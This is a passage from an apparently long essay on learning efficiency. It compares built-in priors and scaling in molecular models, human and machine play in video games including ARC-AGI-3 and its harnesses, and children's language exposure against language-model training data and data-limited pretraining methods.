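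*Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) gives some evidence that built-in structure matters for compute. EquiformerV2, an equivariant network, followed a clear scaling law with an exponent of 0.339, while a plain transformer's error was eight times as high at the larger compute budgets. But the transformer runs provided too little data to fit a scaling law, so they don't show whether the gap would grow with more compute.

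### Models that dropped rotation

AlphaFold 3, a program from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules they bind to. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) removed the equivariant processing that the program's predecessor used. They rotate and shift the structures at random, add random noise to the atoms' positions, and train the network to recover the true positions.

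Abramson and colleagues give practical reasons for dropping equivariance in AlphaFold 3. When they removed most of the complicated geometry from AlphaFold 2, its accuracy fell only modestly. That geometry was also awkward to extend to other molecules because it relied on the regular layout of amino acids. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than earlier specialised tools in nearly every category, so dropping equivariance clearly did not severely reduce its accuracy. But they also changed many other things at the same time, so nobody can say what equivariance would have contributed. Rotation was also a small part of what the network had to learn, because most of it works on relations between pairs of components and only the last module handles coordinates.

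Apple's SimpleFold goes further, using only general-purpose transformer blocks. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that the 3-billion-parameter model achieves results competitive with the best specialised models. Its training data included experimental structures and about 9 million "distilled" structures, which are predictions made by existing models. SimpleFold therefore shows that a plain network can learn what specialised networks have worked out, but not that it could have reached the same results as efficiently from experimental data alone.

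In 2026, plain networks also became competitive at predicting forces. Bigi and colleagues trained PET, a transformer-based network with no built-in rotational symmetry, on large collections of materials. PET matched and could exceed the accuracy of leading equivariant networks, and it ran faster once trained. However, plain networks often needed more passes through the data because they had to learn the symmetries from it. Users can remove much of the remaining error by averaging predictions over several rotations. In a long simulation, they can instead rotate the structure randomly before each step, which adds almost no computation.

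The later *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) extends PET to other physical quantities. Larger models had smaller symmetry errors, and averaging separately trained models reduced the errors further, by half with four models. Some weak quantities that change sign unusually under mirror reflection remained difficult.

Researchers haven't settled whether molecular models gain more from built-in symmetry or from more data. According to the review *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), building in symmetry (equivariance) is most useful with small datasets, and its efficiency gains often disappear once researchers account for the extra parameters it adds. Networks without it may take less compute to run and be easier to scale.

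### Exact symmetries and expensive ones

Much of the disagreement between fields comes from how exact their symmetries are. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, derive the amount of data at which building in a symmetry stops paying:

n* = σ² × d × (d − 1) / ε²

Here σ² measures the noise in the data, d is the dimension of the problem, and ε measures how far the true answer departs from the symmetry. Building in the symmetry helps a network trained on fewer than n* examples and hurts one trained on more. For σ² = 1 and d = 16, the switch comes at 24,000 examples if ε is 0.1 and at 2.4 million if ε is 0.01. If the symmetry is perfect, it never comes. Measurements agreed with the theory in all 108 settings tested, and a small two-layer network showed the same switch, although it was far smaller than a modern vision model.

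Photographs are only roughly symmetric. Sky tends to be at the top, and photographers put their subject near the middle, so position carries some information that convolution discourages a network from using. Convolutional networks don't respect shifts exactly either, mainly because of aliasing, a distortion that arises when a network represents fine detail too coarsely, according to *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022). The same study found that model size, the amount of data or the training recipe can affect learned equivariance more than the architecture does. Since the symmetry is only rough and hundreds of millions of images were available, it makes sense that transformers outperformed convolutional networks.

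The laws of physics, by contrast, don't depend on which way a molecule faces. Mohammad and colleagues' formula therefore implies that no amount of data should make it worthwhile to remove rotational symmetry from a force model. But the formula is based on the number of examples and doesn't include compute. Equivariant operations are complicated and often slow, and about 20,000 orientations is a manageable number to learn from a large dataset. A company can reasonably drop an exact symmetry because enforcing it takes more compute than learning it. Other physical constraints involve the same trade-off. For example, Bigi and colleagues note that predicting forces directly, without guaranteeing that they conserve energy, makes a model two to three times faster.

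These cases show that a built-in prior can raise a scaling exponent, at least over the scales that researchers have tested. But the prior in the force models came from known physics. Language and unfamiliar video games have no known symmetry as exact or as useful as rotation, so a better method for them would have to be more general.

There are some signs that general designs can gain an advantage that grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of language network, grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target error fell. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues raised the scaling exponent of language models by making the network grow during training, for example by running the same layers more times. One such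 model used about a twentieth of the compute to match a version of GPT-3. Part of that saving may come from other advances since GPT-3's release in 2020. Still, the advantage increased with scale, and the method required no built-in knowledge of language.

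## Learning new video games: people against machines

An adult who tries an unfamiliar video game usually makes progress within a minute or two, even without instructions. Engineers can't reproduce this by building a symmetry into a machine, because the next game may follow different rules. People rely on what they already know, and a 2018 experiment measured how much.

### Hiding the clues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions with the same layout and shortest route but different pictures, controls or physics. For each version, they recruited 120 people online, who played only that version and knew nothing about its goal.

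| Version | What it takes away | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 |
| Arrow keys reversed | Habits about controls | about 3 |
| Screen turned on its side | The expectation that things fall downwards | about 3 |
| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | Knowledge of how to climb them | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | What each object is | 4.3 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | Where the player can stand or climb | 4.7 |
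| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | What each object is, with a wrong answer in its place | 6.1 |
| Confusing background, and no two platforms alike | The expectation that similar things behave alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere | Which things are objects at all | 7.7 |
| All visual clues hidden | All the visual knowledge above | 20 |

General expectations mattered more than specific knowledge. Players who couldn't tell what the objects were needed 2.5 minutes more than usual, and players who couldn't tell which blocks were objects needed another 3.4 minutes. When every visual clue was hidden, players died 40 times on average and moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many participants said they could finish only by memorising the level.

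Dubey and colleagues also tested whether a more confusing picture would slow down any learner, regardless of what it already knows. They trained a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game with similar changes. Hiding what the objects were, which things were objects, or where the player could stand made no significant difference. But the program needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which tends to treat similar-looking things the same way.

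The study doesn't show where people's priors come from. People have to learn that keys open doors, but it is less clear whether the more general priors are inherited. Babies expect objects to move as connected wholes at about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. This order roughly matches the importance of the priors in the game. But a two-month-old has had two months of experience, and the chick experiments suggest that an expectation about objects could even come from activity in the retina before birth. The rise from 1.8 to 20 minutes therefore measures what adults know about the look of a game, and evolution could have supplied much or little of that knowledge.

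These priors don't seem to explain the whole gap between people and machines. On an even simpler game, people needed about 3,000 action inputs and the program needed about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. When new pictures hid the clues, people needed 6,500, but the program's figure was still about 600 times as high. Hiding every visual clue in the larger game slowed people 11-fold. If the same slowdown applied to the simpler game, the program would still need about 100 times as many inputs as people. The rest of the gap could come from a better learning rule in people, or from priors that the experiment didn't disrupt, such as the knowledge that games have goals.

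Strong priors can also hurt performance. In another game, players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random wandered into hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

### Atari: from 38 days of play to two hours

Most research on machines that learn video games has used games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), the Atari system that Marcus contrasted with AlphaGo Zero, takes in the pixels on the screen and estimates how many points each possible joystick move will eventually lead to.

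DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts this into 38.5 days of continuous play. Later programs set records with more frames, up to 100 billion, or 52.7 years of play. The review points out that no human record-holder can have practised for that long, because Atari games were not yet that old.

Other researchers limited each program to about two hours of play. They usually report a human-normalised score, which is 0 for random play and 1 for the human reference player:

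score = (program's points − random player's points) ÷ (human's points − random player's points)

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that a program called EfficientZero was the first to beat the human reference on both mean and median score across 26 games under this limit.

| Program | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 38.5 days | 2.20 | 0.96 |
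| EfficientZero | about 2 hours | 1.90 | 1.16 |

EfficientZero reached about the same level as DQN with 1/500 of the data, but its results were uneven. It beat the human reference on only 14 of the 26 games, and a few very high scores can raise the mean.

The program is a modified version of MuZero, whose predictions of what each move will lead to improve mainly through rewards and the results of its searches. Two hours of play provide few rewards. EfficientZero's designers made three changes:

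- After each move, the program compares its prediction of its own internal description of the game with the description it computes from the real next screen. It can therefore learn from every frame, including those in which nobody scores.
- It predicts the total reward over the next few moves, so it doesn't have to guess exactly when a point will arrive.
- It recalculates the training targets for old games with its current network, because its earlier choices no longer reflect how it plays.

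The first change helped most. It works for the same reason as KataGo's prediction of who will own each point on the board.

EfficientZero starts each game with random weights, which is the most important fact about it for the argument against scaling. The argument is right that DQN could have learned from far less data, but EfficientZero does so without any innate knowledge of objects. It manages this partly by using more compute on each frame, since it runs a search before it moves and DQN doesn't. The 500-fold reduction in data therefore didn't bring an equal reduction in compute.

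### Searching for a better learning rule

EfficientZero's designers worked out their changes by hand. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) instead used an automated search to find the learning rule itself. This directly tests the idea that the main advantage animals got from evolution was a good way of learning.

A reinforcement learning rule determines what a network should predict and how its weights should change after each experience. Researchers normally write the rule as a set of formulas. Oh and colleagues replaced most of the formulas with a second network, called a meta-network:

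1. Agents play many games. After each stretch of play, the meta-network produces targets, and each agent adjusts its weights to bring its choices and predictions closer to them.
2. The outer loop measures how well the agents play after these adjustments.
3. Gradient descent changes the meta-network so that its targets lead to better play.
4. When the search is over, researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

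Disco57, one version of a learning rule found by search, had an interquartile mean score of 13.86 on Atari, higher than any earlier rule designed by people, according to a reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). An interquartile mean is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. The search had used the same 57 Atari games, so the score partly reflects preparation for the test. The rule also worked on benchmarks outside the search, which is a better sign. These included ProcGen, whose games generate new levels, and Crafter, a survival game.

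A 2020 forerunner, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found a rule by training only on toy problems. The rule transferred to Atari games, with modest results. A rule that evolved in simple animals would have to transfer in much the same way to be useful to complex ones.

These experiments show that an outer loop can find a better learner than human designers have, and that others can then reuse it. They don't show that the learner is close to human efficiency, because a final score doesn't measure how much play an agent needed to reach it. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods that scale with data and compute may become the main way to design such algorithms. If so, finding the better method that critics of scaling hope for may itself take a great deal of compute, although companies would have to run the search only once.

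### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The Atari programs practised each game before receiving their final scores. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of the same name that instead counts every action from the moment a player first sees a game. Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, can click on a cell, and must work out both the rules and the goal.

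The designers allow only priors they regard as basic to human thought, such as that objects persist or that some things pursue goals. They leave out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They therefore hide what things are but keep the more general clues, whose loss hurt people most in the 2018 experiment.

The score for each level is

level score = (human's actions ÷ machine's actions)²

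with a cap slightly above the human level. If a person needs 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, because the first level is an easy introduction. To limit costs, the testers stop a machine that has used five times as many actions as the human baseline.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them finished. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of people as a group, but a typical person may fail many of them. The baseline is also the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck.

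When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the paper's April revision, 0.50%. Finishing a level earns at least 4% for that level, even at the five-fold limit, so Opus 4.6 finished at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. By late July, Noqta had reported 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.16%, the official figure that Strands Agents cites. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of minimal conditions and 99.9% under others, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

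The scores may have risen so suddenly partly because a model that has inferred a game's rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A modest improvement in inferring the rules can then turn a score near zero into a high one. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games.

### What the harness changes

A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes the model's action to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

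| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping its earlier work evidently helped Astra more than extra reasoning on each turn. On the combinations of game and effort that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

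OpenAI had found the same effect in July and reported it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, a very large improvement in a short time. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

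Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the Provider Adapter is proprietary and rival developers can't use it. That is a good reason to rank models by the Standard harness. But the Provider Adapter may be the fairer test for comparing models with people, because a human player doesn't forget every unwritten thought after each move.

Other harnesses help by including strategies that people worked out for these games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the skill behind the 97.1% must have come from the harness's designers. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its tool-using harness, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

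### Whether the cost has only moved

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. By this measure, it needs less experience with a new game than people do.

Astra doesn't need less compute than people do. The benchmark counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can do any amount of reasoning between them. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Prices are only a rough guide to compute, and most of a player's fee pays for their time. At electricity prices, the energy a player's brain uses during an attempt would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra looks more like learner B in the earlier table, which saves data by calculating more.

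Astra also had vast experience before it saw its first game. A critic of learning from scratch can fairly say that the inefficiency has only moved to pre-training. How wasteful pre-training is depends partly on whether one compares it with a human childhood or with evolution. But the human players also had decades of experience before the test, and Dubey and colleagues' results show how much adults depend on what they already know. A fair comparison has to count earlier experience for both sides or for neither.

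Astra's result does count against the stronger claim that a network that starts from random weights must remain a slow learner. Patel complained that even pre-trained models need too much data for each further skill, but in these games a pre-trained model needed less data than people did. That fits Gwern's point that a slow outer learning process can produce a fast inner one.

However, the games are a narrow test of Patel's claim. Most take a person only minutes, and ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals fixed. Astra can keep everything it learns about a game in its notes or its retained reasoning. A job that takes months to learn may require lasting changes to the weights, which is the slow kind of learning Patel had in mind.

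Astra may also have been trained on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. Their puzzles use numbers for colours, and Google's Gemini 3 used the right colours in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, but a company could still generate thousands of games in the same general style. A model trained on those would have a head start over the members of the public.

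The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition came fairly close to a test of how well a network could play these games without any pre-training on human data. It was a small convolutional network that learned by reinforcement which actions would change the screen, and it scored 12.58%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes its method as an informed search that relied on chance to find a winning combination. This was much less like human play than Astra's method, though the two scores aren't comparable because the preview used only three hidden games.

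Researchers could also test a pre-trained model on new games made the way Dubey and colleagues made theirs. If hiding the objects slowed the model as much as it slows people, its speed would probably depend on similar priors, which it must have learned from data. If it hardly slowed down, pre-training would have given it something closer to a better general way of learning.

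## Language: children against large language models

Before a model like Astra plays its first game, it trains on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount. People who think learning from scratch is wasteful often cite this comparison, and researchers can at least count the words that children and models learn from.

### Counting the words

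The psychologist Michael Frank, in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), estimates that the people around a child produce up to about a million words a month. At that rate, a child hears 60 million words by the age of five and more than 200 million by the age of 20. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, which could bring the total to 400 million by the age of 20. Some children hear only about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of five, and can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

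According to Frank, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 500 billion tokens, and a 2023 leak suggested that another industry model used 3.6 trillion. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion. Dividing each model's tokens by each person's words gives the following ratios.

| Person | Words so far | GPT-3 | Leaked figure | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 83,000 | 600,000 | 6 million |
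| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 8,300 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| Keen reader aged 20 | 400 million | 1,250 | 9,000 | 90,000 |

A token can be a punctuation mark or part of a word, so the ratios would be somewhat lower if both amounts were counted in words.

Frank (2023) estimated that language models receive up to five orders of magnitude more language than children, and at least three more than even the most literate adults. In a talk abstract, Frank (2025) put the gap at three to four orders of magnitude at least, and sometimes as much as six. The higher figure presumably reflects larger training sets, since the amount of language children hear hasn't changed. According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that comes to about 1.1 trillion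 words, which is within the table's range.

A company that doubles its training data also doubles its ratio in the table, even if its learning method is as efficient as before. A fair measure of data efficiency would compare learners at the same level of performance, which this table doesn't do.

### What the ratio leaves out

A model trained on trillions of tokens can discuss tax law, write programs and translate between dozens of languages. No five-year-old can do any of this, and programming is too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for it. The model's additional knowledge therefore accounts for some of the extra text it needs, but how much can't be determined from word counts alone.

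Children also see, hear, touch and taste the things that words refer to, which is one of Frank's explanations for their efficiency. A child who hears "ball" is often looking at one, whereas a language model has to infer what a ball is mainly from other words. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, so sight can't be essential, but they still have their other senses and people to talk to.

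Conversation may matter as much as the senses. Adults often speak to young children in short sentences with a limited vocabulary, and the child can answer, ask or point. Most pre-training text is unrelated to the mistakes the model has just made. Frank suggests that later training on human feedback, which is a little more like a conversation, probably explains why products like ChatGPT respond so appropriately.

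His remaining explanation is evolution, which may give infants some initial knowledge of objects, agents and events, or a brain laid out to acquire it quickly. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, say the central mystery of language learning is how young children become fluent after so little exposure. Linguists have long proposed that children inherit expectations about what a language can be like, so they consider only a small part of the possible grammars.

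Frank also warns that some of the gap may come from differences in testing, because researchers usually give models hard reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with a lot of help. He still expects a gap under comparable tests, because human adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having experienced far less language than the models.

### Models with a child's ration of words

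Limiting a model to roughly as many words as a child hears makes the comparison fairer. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) announced in *Call for Papers*, applies this kind of limit. Two of its tracks supply a fixed collection of text modelled on what children hear, one with 10 million words and the other with 100 million. Another track limits only the amount of text, so entrants can choose their own text and add other kinds of data.

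At Frank's higher rate, a child hears 10 million words in ten months and 100 million in a little over eight years. At his lower rate, even 10 million words takes about eight years.

The organisers test grammar and general language understanding. In a typical grammar test, the model assigns a probability to each of two nearly identical sentences, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence, here the first, the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. This test suits small models because it doesn't require them to follow instructions.

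The best entries in the first round used LTG-BERT, a design that learns by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides. The organisers' *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that these entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to imitate a child's experience by starting with easier material, but this mostly didn't help. In the second round, the best design combined filling in hidden words with predicting the next one. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) also reports a strong relationship between the compute entrants used and their average scores.

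These results greatly reduce the gap for grammar. A hundred million words is less than twice what a child in a talkative household hears by the age of five, so a model evidently doesn't need trillions of tokens to learn which of two sentences is well formed. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that models can predict brain responses to language after training on an amount of language that a child could realistically hear.

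But choosing the better of two sentences is much easier than holding a conversation. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-like amounts of data produced incoherent text at best and couldn't pick up new tasks from a prompt. He mentioned one promising exception, small models that were surprisingly competent after training on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by a larger model. Ordinary text may therefore be poorly suited to training small models, although the larger model needed a huge amount of text before it could write the stories.

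The relationship between compute and scores in BabyLM also suggests that data efficiency may require a lot of compute. An entrant can make up for a shortage of words by training a larger network or by going over the same words many times, like learner B in the earlier table.

### Putting a prior into the starting weights

If children learn language quickly because they inherit expectations about it, giving a network similar expectations should help it learn. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to do this without writing rules into the network itself.

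They started from a symbolic program that Yang and Piantadosi (2022) described in *One model for the learning of language*. It learns formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, AB, ABAB and ABABAB belong to the language "one or more copies of AB". English has similar patterns, since a speaker can keep adding phrases such as "on the table" and "in the library". The program is a Bayesian learner, which means that it weighs each possible rule like this:

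probability of rule given the strings ∝ prior probability of rule × probability of the strings given the rule

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior gives simple rules a higher probability than complicated ones, so the program can often find the right rule from ten or fewer examples. But it takes up to seven days to learn one formal language, and it is nowhere near able to process millions of words of English.

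McCoy and Griffiths transferred this preference for simple rules to an LSTM, the older kind of language network, in the following way:

1. Pick a rule at random according to the Bayesian learner's prior, and generate two sets of strings from it, one for training and one for testing.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the first set.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the second set.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy would make fewer errors after the same training.

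They repeated this 25,000 times, with a new language each time. This outer loop produced a set of starting weights from which a network should quickly learn any language of this kind. Researchers call this meta-learning.

On the 56 formal languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, the LSTM with the new starting weights needed about as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach a given score, and it took at most five minutes per language. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples.

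The gain on English was much smaller. McCoy and Griffiths trained both kinds of LSTM on 8.6 million words parents had spoken to their children. They then measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity is better. The first two rows below come from their 2023 preprint.

| Words of English | Size of network | Random starting weights | New starting weights |
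|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | Small | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| About 4.3 million | Large | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| 8.6 million | Large | 19.75 | 19.66 |

Doubling the text from 4.3 to 8.6 million words reduced the ordinary large network's perplexity from 23.4 to 19.75. If perplexity follows a power law between those points, the new starting weights helped as much as about 13% more text would have at 4.3 million words, and about 2% more at 8.6 million. A five-year-old in a talkative household has heard several times 8.6 million words, so the advantage may disappear well before that age.

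McCoy and Griffiths reply that ordinary text rarely requires the kind of rule they built in, and they looked for cases where it would matter. The new starting weights helped with sentences that pile up phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". These sentences accounted for most of the advantage on one set of grammar tests. With them removed, the network with the new starting weights scored 0.731 and the ordinary network 0.733.

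To check that the intended prior was responsible, the researchers repeated the process with one kind of rule left out. Without repetition rules, the network did worse on formal languages that needed them, as expected. The results on English were less predictable. Parents often say the same sentence twice, and the researchers expected training on copied strings to help the network predict these repeats. The network did predict them better, but one trained without copying rules did just as well.

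### Whether it was a prior at all

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish et al., 2026) argues that the method provides a good starting point but not a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its preference for simple rules against the data throughout learning. The LSTM only starts in a favourable place, and the ordinary training that follows does not factor in simplicity.

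The dispute is partly about the word "prior", since starting weights that favour some solutions are loosely a prior. But Well and colleagues also show that this bias fades with further training. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the examples, depending on how many there were. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55 passes, the network made more errors on new strings, most clearly in languages with more varied strings.

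They also object to the scoring. The original test considered only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which the network had already seen. Well and colleagues tested a language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples with up to 16 As, the network had a perfect score on the original test, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As and stopped too early on longer strings. Yang and Piantadosi's program had learned the rule, which works for any length.

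After ten examples with up to four As, the network counted correctly up to 51. Its starting weights must have contained something useful about counting. More examples did not improve the result, and after 100,000 the network counted correctly only up to 45.

In a comment titled *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers goes further and argues that the simulations don't support the claim that the networks learn English rapidly. His criticism is fair on the perplexity figures. McCoy and Griffiths showed that an outer loop can give a network a tenfold gain on the kind of task the loop prepared it for, but the gain mostly failed to carry over to English. They may have used the wrong rules, since nobody knows what children inherit. Their formal languages also had at most ten symbols, while the English text had about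 17,000 different words.

### Brackets before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, got a larger gain on natural language with a simpler method. They briefly trained a transformer on a formal language, a stage they call "pre-pretraining", and then trained it on web text. Unlike McCoy and Griffiths, they used no outer loop.

The formal languages consisted mostly of brackets. In a nested language, a string such as ([{}]) closes its brackets in the reverse of the order in which it opened them. In a "shuffled" one, a string such as ([{])} must still close every bracket, but the pairs can cross. To predict the next bracket, a network has to keep track of which ones are still open. Predicting the next word in a sentence can require similar tracking. In "the keys that the man lost are here", "are" has to agree with "keys", several words earlier.

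Hu and colleagues predicted that a formal language would help if it had this kind of hierarchical structure and transformers could learn its rule well enough to apply it to longer strings. The shuffled language met both conditions and worked best. A language that repeated a string, such as 123123, didn't reduce the loss on English, and random strings increased it.

The largest test was on a network with a billion parameters. Trained only on web text, it reached a certain loss after 1.63 billion tokens. When it was first trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, a saving of 33%. Each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of natural language. This reduces compute as well as data, so unlike most of the gains from BabyLM, it is the kind of saving learner C makes.

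Hu and colleagues also looked for the source of the gain. A transformer has many attention heads, which pick out the earlier tokens relevant to the current one. After the bracket stage, the researchers identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the network on English and switched off the other half. It did worse than the complete network but much better than when they switched off half the heads at random. The network was therefore reusing what those heads had learned from brackets, which is about as close as this kind of experiment gets to inheriting a circuit.

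Imitation strings, which matched the statistics of short runs of brackets but ignored the rule, helped less than real bracket strings, so the rule itself mattered.

Too much bracket training raised the loss on English, and performance on some kinds of grammar got worse even though the average improved. McCoy and Griffiths had also tried ordinary training on formal languages, and it worked poorly for their purpose, but they used LSTMs and wanted fast learning from a handful of strings. The two results are compatible because training on formal languages first can shorten a long training run without making a network good at learning from ten examples.

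Like brackets, speech directed at children can change how a network generalises. Hu and colleagues mention earlier work in which networks trained on such speech favoured hierarchical grammar more than networks trained on standard text did. That fits Frank's suggestion that the kind of language children hear helps them. Tests of networks trained on 100 million words of web pages may therefore underestimate what a network could learn from the 100 million words a child hears.

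### Recipes that save compute, not data

Companies have had little reason to use text efficiently. Until recently, more was always available, and the usual way to compare two training methods was to give them the same compute. A method that learned more from each page but needed more compute would have done worse in that comparison.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the stock of web text grows by 3% while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. Over five years, that would mean about 16% more text and about a thousand times more compute. The paper asks how well a network can do when text is scarce and compute is unlimited.

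They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, which is close to the number of words Frank thinks a 20-year-old has heard. The obvious approach, training a large network on the same text many times, helped at first, but then the networks overfitted. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Their first remedy was stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

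new weight = old weight − step size × (gradient + decay × old weight)

A weight stays large only if the examples keep giving the network a reason to increase it, so the network has more trouble memorising individual passages. Kim and colleagues found that the best decay setting for their largest networks was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With this change, larger networks did better again. The loss followed the formula

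loss = 0.05 ÷ N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Even an infinitely large network would therefore have a loss of 3.43 on this much text, compared with 3.75 for the best one trained in the standard way.

Their second remedy was an ensemble, in which they trained several networks on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaged the predictions. One theory is that this helps because a single network tends to learn only one of several useful clues in the text, and different networks learn different clues. An ensemble of three networks, each with 300 million parameters, had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size was 3.17.

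The researchers converted these losses into data by asking how much text the standard method would need to match them.

| Method | Best result they trained | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 times as much text | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble | 3.75 times as much text | 5.17 times |

The limits are extrapolated from other extrapolations, so the results from models that were actually trained are more trustworthy. Tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave similar factors. The fitted exponents for data were all between 0.23 and 0.24, so the methods seem to improve the constant without changing the exponent.

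The best ensemble had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each and went over the text about 16 times, which takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A company trying to save compute would follow the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter and train a network of 10 million parameters on the same text once, using about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The ensemble takes around 10,000 times as much compute, though it also learns far more from the text. Exploiting any data overhang with this method would therefore require spending a lot on hardware.

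Users don't have to run the whole ensemble to get most of its benefit. Kim and colleagues had eight networks generate new text, mixed it with the original, and trained one network of 300 million parameters on the result. This single network kept 83% of the improvement. More surprisingly, text from just one network improved a new network of the same size. The process added no new information about the world, so the first network must not have learned everything it could from the original text.

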